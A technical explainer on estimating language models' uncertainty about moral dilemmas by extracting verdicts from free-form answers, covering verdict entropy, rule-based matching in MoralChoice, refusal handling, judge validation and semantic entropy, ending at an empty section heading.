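# Extracting moral verdicts from free-form language model answers to estimate uncertainty

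## What it means to extract a verdict and measure uncertainty from it

A large language model writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations, so two answers to the same question can differ in wording alone or also in their conclusions. Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times and measuring how much the conclusions vary. For factual questions, they can also check the answers against the truth. Most moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the variation matters more. Before researchers can measure it, someone has to decide what each answer's conclusion is.

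An answer's verdict is its moral conclusion, for example "permissible" or "wrong", and extraction assigns a verdict to a written answer. This is difficult for free-form answers because a model uses its own words and may write several paragraphs without stating a conclusion outright. Researchers could ask for a label instead, which is simple to analyse, but *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, describes closed answers as artificial and open answers as closer to most real use. Requiring a yes or no also introduces biases because, as Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all coincide in one token.

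### Ten answers to one question

Here is an everyday dilemma: "I promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. My sister, who lives abroad, just told me that Saturday is the only day she'll be in town. Is it wrong to cancel on my friend?"

A researcher asks a model the same moral question ten times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. She allows two verdicts, and counts eight answers as "wrong" and two as "permissible". The shares, 0.8 and 0.2, estimate how likely the model is to reach each verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines this procedure formally. It samples M answers, uses a function to map each answer to one of the possible actions, and divides the count for each action by M.

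Entropy turns the shares into a single number. The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948):

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers with verdict k, and a verdict with no answers adds nothing to the sum. For the 8-2 split this gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. A 10-0 split gives 0, and a 5-5 split gives 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The measure rises steeply at first, so a 9-1 split gives 0.47 bits.

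With more than two verdicts, the maximum entropy is higher. It equals log₂ K bits for K categories, and the model reaches it by giving every verdict equally often. Some researchers use the natural logarithm, so figures from different papers can be in different units. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for instance, uses six answers per scenario and three categories, and states a maximum of about 1.10 nats, or 1.58 bits. Normalised entropy divides H by log K, which removes the unit and puts every result between 0 and 1.

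Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, calculated normalised entropy from fifteen answers per dilemma, with five possible verdicts. The models had to supply the verdict label themselves. Over 200 dilemmas, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. One dissenting answer among fifteen gives about 0.15, so even DeepSeek's average corresponds to roughly one dissenting answer per dilemma. Normalised entropy also depends on the number of categories, so a 5-5 split between two verdicts scores 1 if the scheme lists only those two and 0.43 if it lists five.

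The result also depends on temperature, a sampling setting. The lower it is, the more often a model picks its most likely continuations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at 0.4 and Scherrer and colleagues at 1, so any comparison of their entropies has to account for the difference.

Entropy estimated from only ten answers also tends to be too low. If a model would reach a minority verdict 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but about a third of ten-answer samples will contain no minority verdict and give an entropy of zero. If the model is evenly split between two verdicts, ten answers give 0.92 bits on average instead of 1. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias on factual questions, where entropy computed from the raw counts in small samples fell below a reference value based on a hundred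 answers. The bias gets worse when there are many possible categories, because a small sample misses some of them.

### Answers that take no side

Two verdicts rarely cover everything a model writes. Suppose the researcher returns to the eight answers she filed under "wrong" and reads them more slowly. Five of them do settle on that side. She had put the other three there only because they stopped short of giving permission. These invented replies to the Saturday question show the types she might meet:

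- Committed: "You gave your word and your friend has planned around it. Cancelling would be wrong."
- Hedged: "I lean towards keeping the promise, though I could easily be persuaded otherwise."
- Conditional: "If your friend can still find other help, cancelling is fine. If not, it isn't."
- Mixed: "A promise deserves respect, and so does a rare day with your sister. There is a good case for either."
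- Refusal: "I'm not able to advise on personal relationships."

The hedged, conditional and mixed replies are all undecided, but in different ways. A hedge differs from a commitment only in degree, and two careful readers can draw the line between them in different places. The conditional reply contains two fairly firm verdicts, one for each state of the facts, but the question doesn't specify which state holds. A refusal doesn't address the question.

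Published category schemes handle these types differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, distinguishes declining to answer from answering without taking a position, but counts both as refusals. Huang keeps a category for "no clear commitment" and records refusals separately. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave their human coders separate categories for answers that are uncertain or say it depends, refusals, and answers that call an action permissible but not required. The prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* told the models to take a clear stance and avoid neutrality, which discourages undecided answers.

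### What merging categories does to the entropy

With four categories, the same ten answers split into five "wrong", two "permissible", two undecided and one refusal. This raises the entropy from the earlier 0.72 bits to 1.76, although the model and its answers have not changed.

The chain rule accounts for the whole difference. Fine-grained entropy equals the entropy of the merged categories plus the average entropy within the merged groups, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

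H(fine) = H(merged) + Σ w₉ H(within group g), where w₉ is the share of answers in group g

The two-verdict count put eight answers in one group. Those answers split 5-2-1, which has an entropy of 1.30 bits. The two "permissible" answers formed a group with no internal spread, so the total entropy is 0.72 + 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.76 bits. Shannon made this rule one of three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. The other two are that it changes smoothly with the probabilities and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes. He then proved that entropy is the only formula with all three, up to the choice of unit.

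The entropy within a group is never negative, so merging categories cannot raise the total. The table shows four schemes applied to the ten answers.

| Category scheme | Counts | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Permissible", and everything else as "wrong" | 2, 8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| "Wrong", "permissible", no position (refusals included) | 5, 2, 3 | 1.49 | 0.94 |
| "Wrong", "permissible", undecided, refusal | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
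| Committed answers only, the other three discarded | 5, 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Normalising does not make the schemes comparable. Merging the refusal with the undecided answers, as Timoneda's scheme would, lowers the entropy from 1.76 to 1.49 bits but raises the normalised value, because the maximum possible entropy falls by a larger proportion. Merging categories never raises the entropy, but discarding answers can raise or lower it. If eight of ten answers were undecided, one said "wrong" and one said "permissible", the entropy would be 0.92 bits with the undecided answers included and 1 bit when calculated from the other two alone.

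### Doubt within an answer and spread between answers

None of these figures measures how doubtful an answer sounds. If all ten replies to the Saturday question are "it depends", all ten get the verdict "undecided" and the entropy is zero. If five replies firmly condemn cancelling and five firmly allow it, the entropy is one bit, though no reply expresses doubt.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes linguistic uncertainty from intrinsic uncertainty. Linguistic uncertainty is the doubt an answer expresses in words, such as "I might be mistaken". Intrinsic uncertainty is high when the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. The paper argues that models should make the two match and that current models do this poorly.

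Their argument covers factual questions with a clear true answer, not contested claims, and only partly carries over to moral questions. When a model answers a trivia question with "I'm not sure", the hedge is faithful if the model might well give a different answer on another attempt. But a model can answer a moral question with "it depends" ten times out of ten because the question leaves out a fact that matters. The entropy is then zero, which shows that the model responds consistently but not that it favours a side.

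*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) measured both spread and stated indecision, using dilemmas in which two patients need the same kidney. When respondents had to pick a patient, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority for that dilemma, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight language models. The models also rarely expressed indecision when given a way to do so, such as flipping a coin, so low spread and little stated indecision went together in these tests. The comparison with people needs some care because the human figure reflects disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from repeated runs of one system. For free-form answers, reporting the share of undecided answers alongside the entropy lets readers see both quantities.

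### Assigning the verdicts and checking them

Scherrer and colleagues list three ways to extract a verdict from an answer. A rule matches fixed wording in the answer, such as a restatement of one of the options. Clustering groups answers that share a meaning, without predefined categories, and the entropy of those groups is the semantic entropy. A judge is a language model prompted to read another model's answer and assign it a verdict.

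Researchers need to compare any method's output with verdicts that people assigned by hand. Suppose someone collects a hundred answers to the Saturday question, sets refusals aside, sorts the rest by verdict herself and then runs a judge on them. A confusion matrix shows, for each true verdict, how often the judge assigned each possible verdict. The numbers here are invented.

| Verdict by hand | Judge: "wrong" | Judge: "permissible" | Judge: undecided | Total |
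| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wrong" | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| "Permissible" | 2 | 22 | 1 | 25 |
| Undecided | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 67 | 28 | 5 | 100 |

Judge and human agree on 82 answers. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, because both use "wrong" so often. Kappa subtracts it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.82. The chance agreement pₑ comes from multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products, which gives 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.48. Kappa is therefore 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

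People sometimes disagree about which verdict an answer gives, so hand-assigned verdicts are an imperfect standard for the truth. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two annotators sort 100 pieces of free-form advice into five verdicts, using a sample with extra ambiguous cases. The annotators agreed 66.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.57.

Kappa still covers all the verdicts at once, and it can look respectable while the judge does badly on one of them. F1 scores each category separately. It combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of a verdict that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that the judge finds:

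F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge's F1 is 0.90 for "wrong", 0.83 for "permissible" and 0.30 for "undecided". It labeled five answers undecided, three of them correctly, for a precision of 0.60. Fifteen answers were truly undecided, so its recall was only 0.20. These errors also change the entropy, which in this example falls from 1.35 bits with the hand-assigned verdicts to 1.12 bits with the judge's.

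Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so the fifteen undecided answers count as much as the sixty that condemn. In this example it is 0.68, well below the 82% accuracy. Elkins and Chun required a macro-F1 of at least 0.70 before a judge could replace their human coders, so this hypothetical judge would narrowly miss their threshold.

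## MoralChoice: matching answers to two listed actions by rule

The simplest way to extract a verdict is to tell the model which words to use and then look for them in its answer. Scherrer and colleagues did this in 2023 with MoralChoice, a survey of moral dilemmas for language models, and gave an early formal account of the procedure from sampled text to entropy. The 28 models they surveyed, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, are now outdated, but researchers still use the method.

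### The survey

Each scenario has a short description and two actions. In one of them, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die, and the actions are "I refuse to assist in suicide" and "I assist in suicide". This is one of 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where neither action is clearly better. Another 687 are low-ambiguity, such as a driver who can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. (The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

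Three paid annotators checked that each low-ambiguity scenario had a clearly preferable action, but the researchers judged the ambiguity of the high-ambiguity scenarios themselves. There is therefore no measure of how evenly people would split on those scenarios, and no way to tell whether a model's entropy on them is too high or too low.

The survey presents each scenario to the model using three question templates. Under the A/B template, the model must choose which action it would take and reply only with A or B. Under the Repeat template, it must copy out the chosen action exactly. Under the Compare template, it must answer yes or no to whether it prefers the first action to the second. Each template appears with the actions in both orders, which makes six question forms. Scherrer and colleagues sampled ten answers per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the others, giving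 sixty or thirty answers per scenario, at a temperature of 1. They also instructed the models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot".

### From answers to action entropy

The quantity they wanted to estimate is the action likelihood, the probability that a model's answer expresses a preference for a given action:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every text s that expresses a preference for action a in scenario x

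Nobody can list all those texts, so the researchers estimated each action's likelihood from the share of sampled answers that matched it, as in the ten-answer example. Their mapping function, g, takes both the question and the answer as input, because "yes" to the Compare template means one action in the first ordering and the other in the second.

Action entropy is the verdict entropy of the two likelihoods for one question form. To get a figure for the scenario, Scherrer and colleagues averaged the likelihoods over all six forms and took the entropy of the average, which they call the marginal action entropy. It follows from their definitions that this figure has two parts:

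marginal entropy = average entropy within a form + average divergence between forms

The divergence measures how far each form's likelihoods lie from the six-form average. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a plain-language summary of the work, gives the example of a model that always picks the action listed first. Its entropy is zero within every form, but each action's likelihood averaged over both orderings is 0.5. The marginal entropy is therefore 1 bit, all of it due to the order of the options.

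Three small OpenAI models had high marginal entropy on the low-ambiguity scenarios, although they were fairly certain within each question form. When the researchers read the answers, they traced the inconsistency to the option order and the choice of template. Marginal entropy alone can't distinguish these models from the smallest models from Google and BigScience, which also had high marginal entropy but treated the forms alike and were uncertain in all of them.

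The split also requires a temperature above 0, because at 0 a model gives the same answer to a form every time and the entropy within forms is always zero. In a follow-up test of four settings, Scherrer and colleagues found that only the ordinary sampling setting let them separate a model's own uncertainty from its sensitivity to wording.

### Three matching steps

For g, they used string rules, which compare the characters of an answer with a list of accepted replies. To see how this works, suppose the Saturday dilemma had two listed actions, "I keep my promise to my friend" and "I cancel on my friend". The rules run in order, and the replies here are invented:

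1. Exact match. The reply is "I cancel on my friend", word for word.
2. Expanded match. The reply is "I would choose: I cancel on my friend", and this variation is on a list of common ones that the researchers compiled from initial experiments.
3. Stem match. The reply is "I cancelled on my friend". The rule cuts the words in the reply and in the accepted answers down to their stems, so that "cancelled" and "cancel" become the same string, and compares again.

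A reply that fails all three steps is invalid. The second step depends on which models the researchers tried first, because a later model may phrase its answers in ways that aren't on the list.

The rules rarely failed with these models and prompts. The invalid rate was below 1% for most models on the low-ambiguity scenarios and around 1% on the high-ambiguity ones, with higher rates for smaller models. Refusals were a separate problem. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, only Google's text-bison-001 refused, returning an empty answer in about 1% of queries. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, several models refused despite the instruction not to, and the paper reports relatively high refusal rates for three small models, text-bison-001 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

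### What the models chose

On low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the action that annotators preferred. On high-ambiguity scenarios, most had high entropy, but seven models, all large for their model family, had an average marginal entropy of about 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues equate this with a split of roughly 80-20 between the two actions and conclude that these models have clear preferences in most of the scenarios.

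An average entropy of 0.7 bits could also come from a model that splits evenly on 70% of scenarios and always gives the same answer on the rest. Differences in wording can produce a similar number. A model that always picks one action in five question forms and always picks the other in the sixth has a marginal entropy of 0.65 bits, even though it never varies its answer to the same prompt.

The 2023 finding that most models are uncertain in ambiguous cases describes the models of that time, and newer models behave differently. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, some of them slightly reworded, to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same six question forms, ten samples and temperature. For 19 of the 22, the median likelihood of the action that breaks a moral rule was below 0.5,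 and for most providers the newer releases kept to the rules more firmly than the older ones.

### When there is no valid answer

The definition of action likelihood allows for answers that choose neither action. If nine answers in ten are refusals, the two likelihoods add up to only 0.1. Entropy is calculated from shares that add up to 1, so Scherrer and colleagues discard the invalid answers and divide each action's count by the number of valid answers. If there are no valid answers, they set the likelihood for that question form to 0.5.

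The table shows what this does to ten answers to one form. The last column counts refusal as a third verdict instead.

| Ten answers to one form | Likelihood of action 1 | Action entropy (bits) | Entropy with refusal as a verdict (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 for action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for action 1, 9 refusals | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 refusals | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for each action, 8 refusals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
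| 5 for each action | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Nine refusals and one choice give an entropy of zero, the same as ten identical choices, but ten refusals give the maximum. A model that always refuses gets the same entropy as one that chooses each action half the time, even though the refusing model is consistent.

As a likelihood, 0.5 is a reasonable placeholder because it favours neither action. But entropy is highest at 0.5, so the placeholder gives these answers the maximum possible entropy.

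Averaging over forms makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. A model that always refuses in five forms and always picks action 1 in the sixth has an average likelihood of 0.58 for action 1 and a marginal entropy of 0.98 bits. If one refusal in each of the five forms is replaced with a choice of action 1, the likelihood rises to 1 and the entropy falls to 0. Changing five answers out of sixty therefore moves the entropy by almost its full range.

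The effect on the 2023 results depends on the model. The default rarely applied to models whose answers were nearly all valid. The effect is less clear for GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-bison-001, because they are among both the five models with relatively high refusal rates and the seven with clear preferences. Their average of the remaining answers and the 0.5 defaults could be too low or too high, depending on whether they refused every prompt in a question form or only some.

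Sauter and Schirmer kept the default of 0.5, which could produce an apparent shift in judgment where none occurred. They measured how added context, such as making the hostages in a kidnapping your own family, changes how likely a model is to break a rule. Suppose a model breaks the rule 10% of the time in the original scenario and always refuses to answer the new version. The method records a large move towards rule-breaking, from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the model chose neither action in the new version. Refused and invalid answers together were under 5% for most of their models, so the effect on the averages is probably small, except for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had far more of them.

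Other papers handle missing answers differently. On multiple-choice tests, *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random if all its search patterns fail to find an answer. For ten refusals of a moral question with two options, random picks would give an average entropy of about 0.92 bits, little better than 1 bit. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark for simulated survey responses, excludes invalid outputs but also reports results with every invalid output counted as a failed prediction, because the missing answers may differ systematically from the rest.

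The same idea works for entropy. Suppose ten answers contain six for action 1, one for action 2 and three refusals. Discarding the refusals gives an entropy of 0.59 bits. Counting all three as action 1 gives 0.47 bits, and counting them all as action 2 gives 0.97 bits. Reporting that range shows how much the missing answers could matter. The range assumes that the model would have chosen one of the two actions each time it refused, which may be false, so the refusal rate should be reported with it.

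### Why string rules fail on open advice

String rules work well when the model repeats an answer from a list. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used them on tests of sexism, racism and morality with listed answer options. The researchers checked 100 outputs per model by hand and found that the rules had handled at least 98% correctly, counting a refusal as correct if the rules recorded it as a missing value.

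Rule-based matching becomes less accurate as answers become more free-form. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested rule-based grading on 36 models and 15 tasks. They asked every model to end with a line that began "Final answer:", extracted what followed, and compared it with the reference answer. They then checked the resulting grades against those of a model judge that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The rules gave the same grade as the judge in 88% to 93% of cases on five of the six multiple-choice tasks, but in only 67% to 77% on four tasks where the model had to draw its answer from a passage.

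Most of the trouble with passages came after the answer had been found. Gemma-3 27B followed the required format almost perfectly, yet rule-based grading underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points, often because a wordy answer didn't match a short reference. The errors also varied by model. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking under rule-based grading, so a comparison between two models can partly reflect how each one writes.

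Moral advice is harder still, since it usually has neither a marked final line nor a reference answer to match. Another invented reply to the Saturday question is "Some people would call it wrong to cancel. Given how rarely you see your sister, I don't agree." This reply permits cancelling, but a rule that matches the word "wrong" would classify it as a condemnation.

Arithmetic answers cause the same problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to one set of outputs. A strict rule, which required a marker before the answer, extracted 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number extracted 1,192. A looser set of patterns extracted only 720 because it also picked up numbers from intermediate steps. Moral advice that discusses both sides likewise contains many intermediate verdicts, and its last moral word may not state its conclusion.

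These errors can raise or lower the entropy because of how the model words its replies. If ten replies all permit cancelling but five mention the word "wrong", a loose rule could produce a 5-5 split and 1 bit of entropy where the true value is zero. If all ten open with "cancelling can be wrong" and then reach different conclusions, the same rule could produce zero. A strict rule that matches none of the ten leaves the question form without a valid answer, and the 0.5 default then gives an entropy of 1 bit.

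One repair is to ask the model to restate its final answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) adds this step and reports better results than with handwritten extraction rules. This is risky for moral questions, because a model that hedged at first may commit to an answer when asked for a final one.

Another fix is to apply the rules first and use a judge for the answers they miss. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian exam questions, needed the judge for about half of its answers. Sauter and Schirmer also added a model-based classifier after their string rules to handle longer and more complex replies. Their combined procedure can return either action, "refusal" or "invalid", but it has no category for an answer that addresses the dilemma and stays undecided. Because the judge reads only the answers that the rules couldn't match, its accuracy on a random sample of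 all answers could overstate its accuracy on the ones it has to sort.

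## Semantic entropy and semantic graph entropy: comparing answers by meaning

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups, so it doesn't need the list of expected wordings that string rules depend on. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for factual questions. Moral questions are harder because answers usually give reasons as well as a verdict, and two answers with the same verdict but different reasons do not mean the same thing.

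### The algorithm

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 1.36 bits. Merging the two that name Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. This example comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who report the entropies in nats, as 0.94 and 0.33.

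The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A small classifier called DeBERTa reads two answers, each with the question in front of it, and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.
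3. Cluster. Take the answers in turn and compare each with one member of every existing cluster. If it matches, it joins that cluster, and otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Weight the clusters. Either add up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each cluster, or simply count the answers.
5. Compute the entropy of the weights.

The question has to be included in step 2 because "Paris" on its own entails nothing.

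Adding probabilities in step 4 gives long answers too little weight. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so it shrinks with every added word, and two paragraphs of advice would count for almost nothing next to a one-line reply. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities of the pieces. It also proposes the counting version for models whose probabilities are hidden, and reports that it performs about as well. McCabe and colleagues later compared the two sets of weights on five models and found them nearly identical. The moral examples here use counts, which also make semantic entropy directly comparable with verdict entropy because both are then calculated from shares of answers.

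### What the tests on factual questions established

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicts mistakes. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, now long outdated, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Ten answers to a trivia question fell into 3.89 clusters on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

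Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to 30 combinations of models and tasks, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They wanted to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method misses misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats every time, because repeating the same answer gives low semantic entropy.

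Even these results depend on who marks the answers. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if it overlapped enough with a reference answer, while Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that changing the marking method reorders the uncertainty measures. By picking the most favourable one, they could raise the share of tests in which semantic entropy ranked among the top three from 12.5% to 33.3%. If the marking errors are random, with probability p, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5:

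AUROC with errors = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

A true value of 0.79 would appear as 0.73 if 10% of the marks were wrong. Errors that favour certain kinds of answer are worse, because they can change which measure scores best. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges, and found that using four judges instead of one roughly halved the variation.

Most moral dilemmas have no reference answer, so neither this validation nor the choice of settings carries over directly. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for predicting mistakes, but there is no equivalent test for a dilemma. Evidence about the clustering itself can carry over.

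That evidence is mixed. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on passage questions. But Farquhar and colleagues show a case where the algorithm separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated the model as uncertain about when a television service was launched. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives further examples, including one where the classifier did not classify "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as equivalent, apparently because only one mentions the body.

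McCabe and colleagues compared the models' clusters with those of an annotator, who sorted a hundred GPT-4o-mini answers to each of 131 short questions by meaning. Where the annotator found several meanings, two entailment models agreed with the annotator on 84% and 85% of answer pairs. Where every answer meant the same thing, an updated DeBERTa agreed on 89% of pairs and a prompted GPT-4o-mini on only 80%. Such errors can inflate the entropy considerably. Putting just one of ten equivalent answers in its own cluster separates 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, and raises the entropy from zero to 0.47 bits.

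### One verdict, four reasons

All ten answers to the Saturday question could say that cancelling on the friend is wrong but give different reasons. Four might say that a promise is binding, three that the friend has planned the day around the help, two that the sister could be seen in the evening, and one that the friend would do the same for you. An accurate entailment test would put these in four clusters, because "cancelling is wrong, since you promised" does not entail "cancelling is wrong, since you could see your sister in the evening". The semantic entropy of this 4-3-2-1 split is 1.85 bits, although the verdict entropy is zero.

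The chain rule separates the two kinds of disagreement, provided that no cluster contains answers with different verdicts:

H(meaning) = H(verdict) + Σ pᵥ H(reasons within verdict v), where pᵥ is the share of answers with verdict v

The table keeps the clusters at 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers and changes only which verdict each one supports.

| Clusters saying "wrong" | Clusters saying "permissible" | Semantic entropy (bits) | Part due to verdicts | Part due to reasons |
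| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | none | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy is the same for a model that always condemns cancelling and for one that condemns it half the time. To tell them apart, someone has to label each cluster with the verdict it supports. If the clusters are reliable, this takes less work than reading all the answers, because each cluster needs only one label.

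Longer answers make the problem worse. If each of the ten answers includes a point the others leave out, no two entail each other, and the algorithm returns ten clusters and an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. A model that writes long advice could reach this maximum on every question, regardless of its verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages, which may agree on some claims and differ on others.

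The entailment test produces information that could help, but semantic entropy discards it. Two answers that condemn cancelling for unrelated reasons should come out as "neutral", while a condemnation and a permission should come out as "contradiction". Semantic entropy treats both results as "not equivalent". Kernel Language Entropy, one of the alternatives that McCabe and colleagues tested, scores entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and computes an entropy from the network of these similarities. Answers with the same verdict would then usually count as closer than answers with opposite ones. The method was among the best in their tests, but those tests used only factual questions.

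### Conditional answers and the order of comparison

The conditional reply from the first section was "If your friend can still find other help, cancelling is fine. If not, it isn't." Because the question leaves open whether the friend has other help, this reply doesn't entail "cancelling is fine" or "cancelling is wrong". Neither of those answers entails the conditional reply. It therefore gets its own cluster, which is reasonable because it takes neither side.

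But answers that depend on different conditions also go into different clusters. Suppose all ten answers are conditional, with five depending on whether the friend has other help, three on how much notice you give and two on when your sister will next visit. The semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. With a single category for undecided answers, all ten would fall into it and the entropy would be zero.

Refusals have the opposite problem, because ten refusals in similar words form one cluster with zero entropy. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues overrode this result by setting the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". That makes sense for factual questions, where such a reply suggests that the model lacks the relevant information. For a moral question, it would have the same effect as the 0.5 default in MoralChoice,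 which gives a model that always refuses the entropy of a coin toss.

The strict test can also be too strict, so in that same experiment they relaxed it. Two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This accepts "1998" and "1 October 1998", but it is risky for moral answers. Here are three invented ones:

- A: "Your promise is a reason to help your friend, and it outweighs your sister's visit. Cancelling is wrong."
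- B: "Your promise is a reason to help your friend."
- C: "Your promise is a reason to help your friend, but your sister's visit outweighs it. Cancelling is fine."

A and C each entail B, and B contradicts neither, but A and C contradict each other. Under the relaxed relation, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, so the relation is not transitive.

The result now depends on which answer the algorithm processes first, because it compares each new answer with only one member of a cluster, usually the earliest. If B comes first, A and C both join it, and the entropy is zero even though the cluster contains opposite verdicts. If A or C comes first, A and C end up in separate clusters, B joins whichever of them came first, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. B comes first in two of the six possible orders. None of the six gives the verdict entropy, which is 1.58 bits if B counts as undecided.

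When a cluster contains more than one verdict, the chain rule needs another term:

H(meaning) + H(verdict within clusters) = H(verdict) + H(reasons within verdicts)

Here each "within" term is an average weighted by group size. Semantic entropy can therefore be higher or lower than verdict entropy, so it is not an upper limit on disagreement about the verdict.

With the strict test, this shouldn't happen in theory because mutual entailment is transitive, which both papers use to justify comparing an answer with only one member of each cluster. But a classifier's decisions need not be transitive. It might label "cancelling would be wrong" as equivalent to "cancelling would be unfair", and the latter as equivalent to "cancelling would be a bit inconsiderate", but not label the first and last as equivalent. Shuffling the answers and clustering them again requires no new samples from the model,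 and the range of results shows how much the order matters.

### Extracting a short verdict before clustering

Farquhar and colleagues ran into a version of the reasons problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, and that difference doesn't show whether the model is sure of either. They therefore had a model list the factual claims in each biography and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave new answers to those questions in as few words as possible, and they clustered the answers.

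The procedure is simpler for a moral dilemma because the question already exists. A second model reads each answer and states the answer's verdict in a few words, and the algorithm clusters these verdicts. The ten condemnations with four reasons all become "wrong" or something equivalent, so the entropy falls from 1.85 bits to zero. For the three rows of the table above, the procedure would give the verdict entropies of 0, 0.47 and 1 bit.

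It matters that the verdict comes from the answer already written, because a request for one or two words would remove the hedging that a study of moral uncertainty may want to record. Farquhar and colleagues asked for new, short answers partly because GPT-4 otherwise tended to hedge at length.

Clustering short verdicts can handle unexpected answers better than a fixed list of categories can. For example, the verdict that cancelling is "allowed, but you owe your friend a favour" can form its own cluster instead of being forced into "permissible" or some other existing label.

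This method still requires a decision about how finely to divide the answers. If the verdicts extracted from the ten conditional replies keep the condition, as in "depends on whether your friend has other help", they form three clusters and the entropy stays at 1.49 bits. If the extraction model writes only "it depends", they form one cluster and the entropy is zero. A category scheme makes this choice in its list of verdicts. Here the choice depends on the wording of the extraction prompt, where it is easier to miss. If the prompt doesn't specify whether to keep conditions, the extraction model may keep them for some answers and drop them for others. The extraction model also does the work of a judge and can make the same errors.

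### Semantic graph entropy: moral answers as points in space

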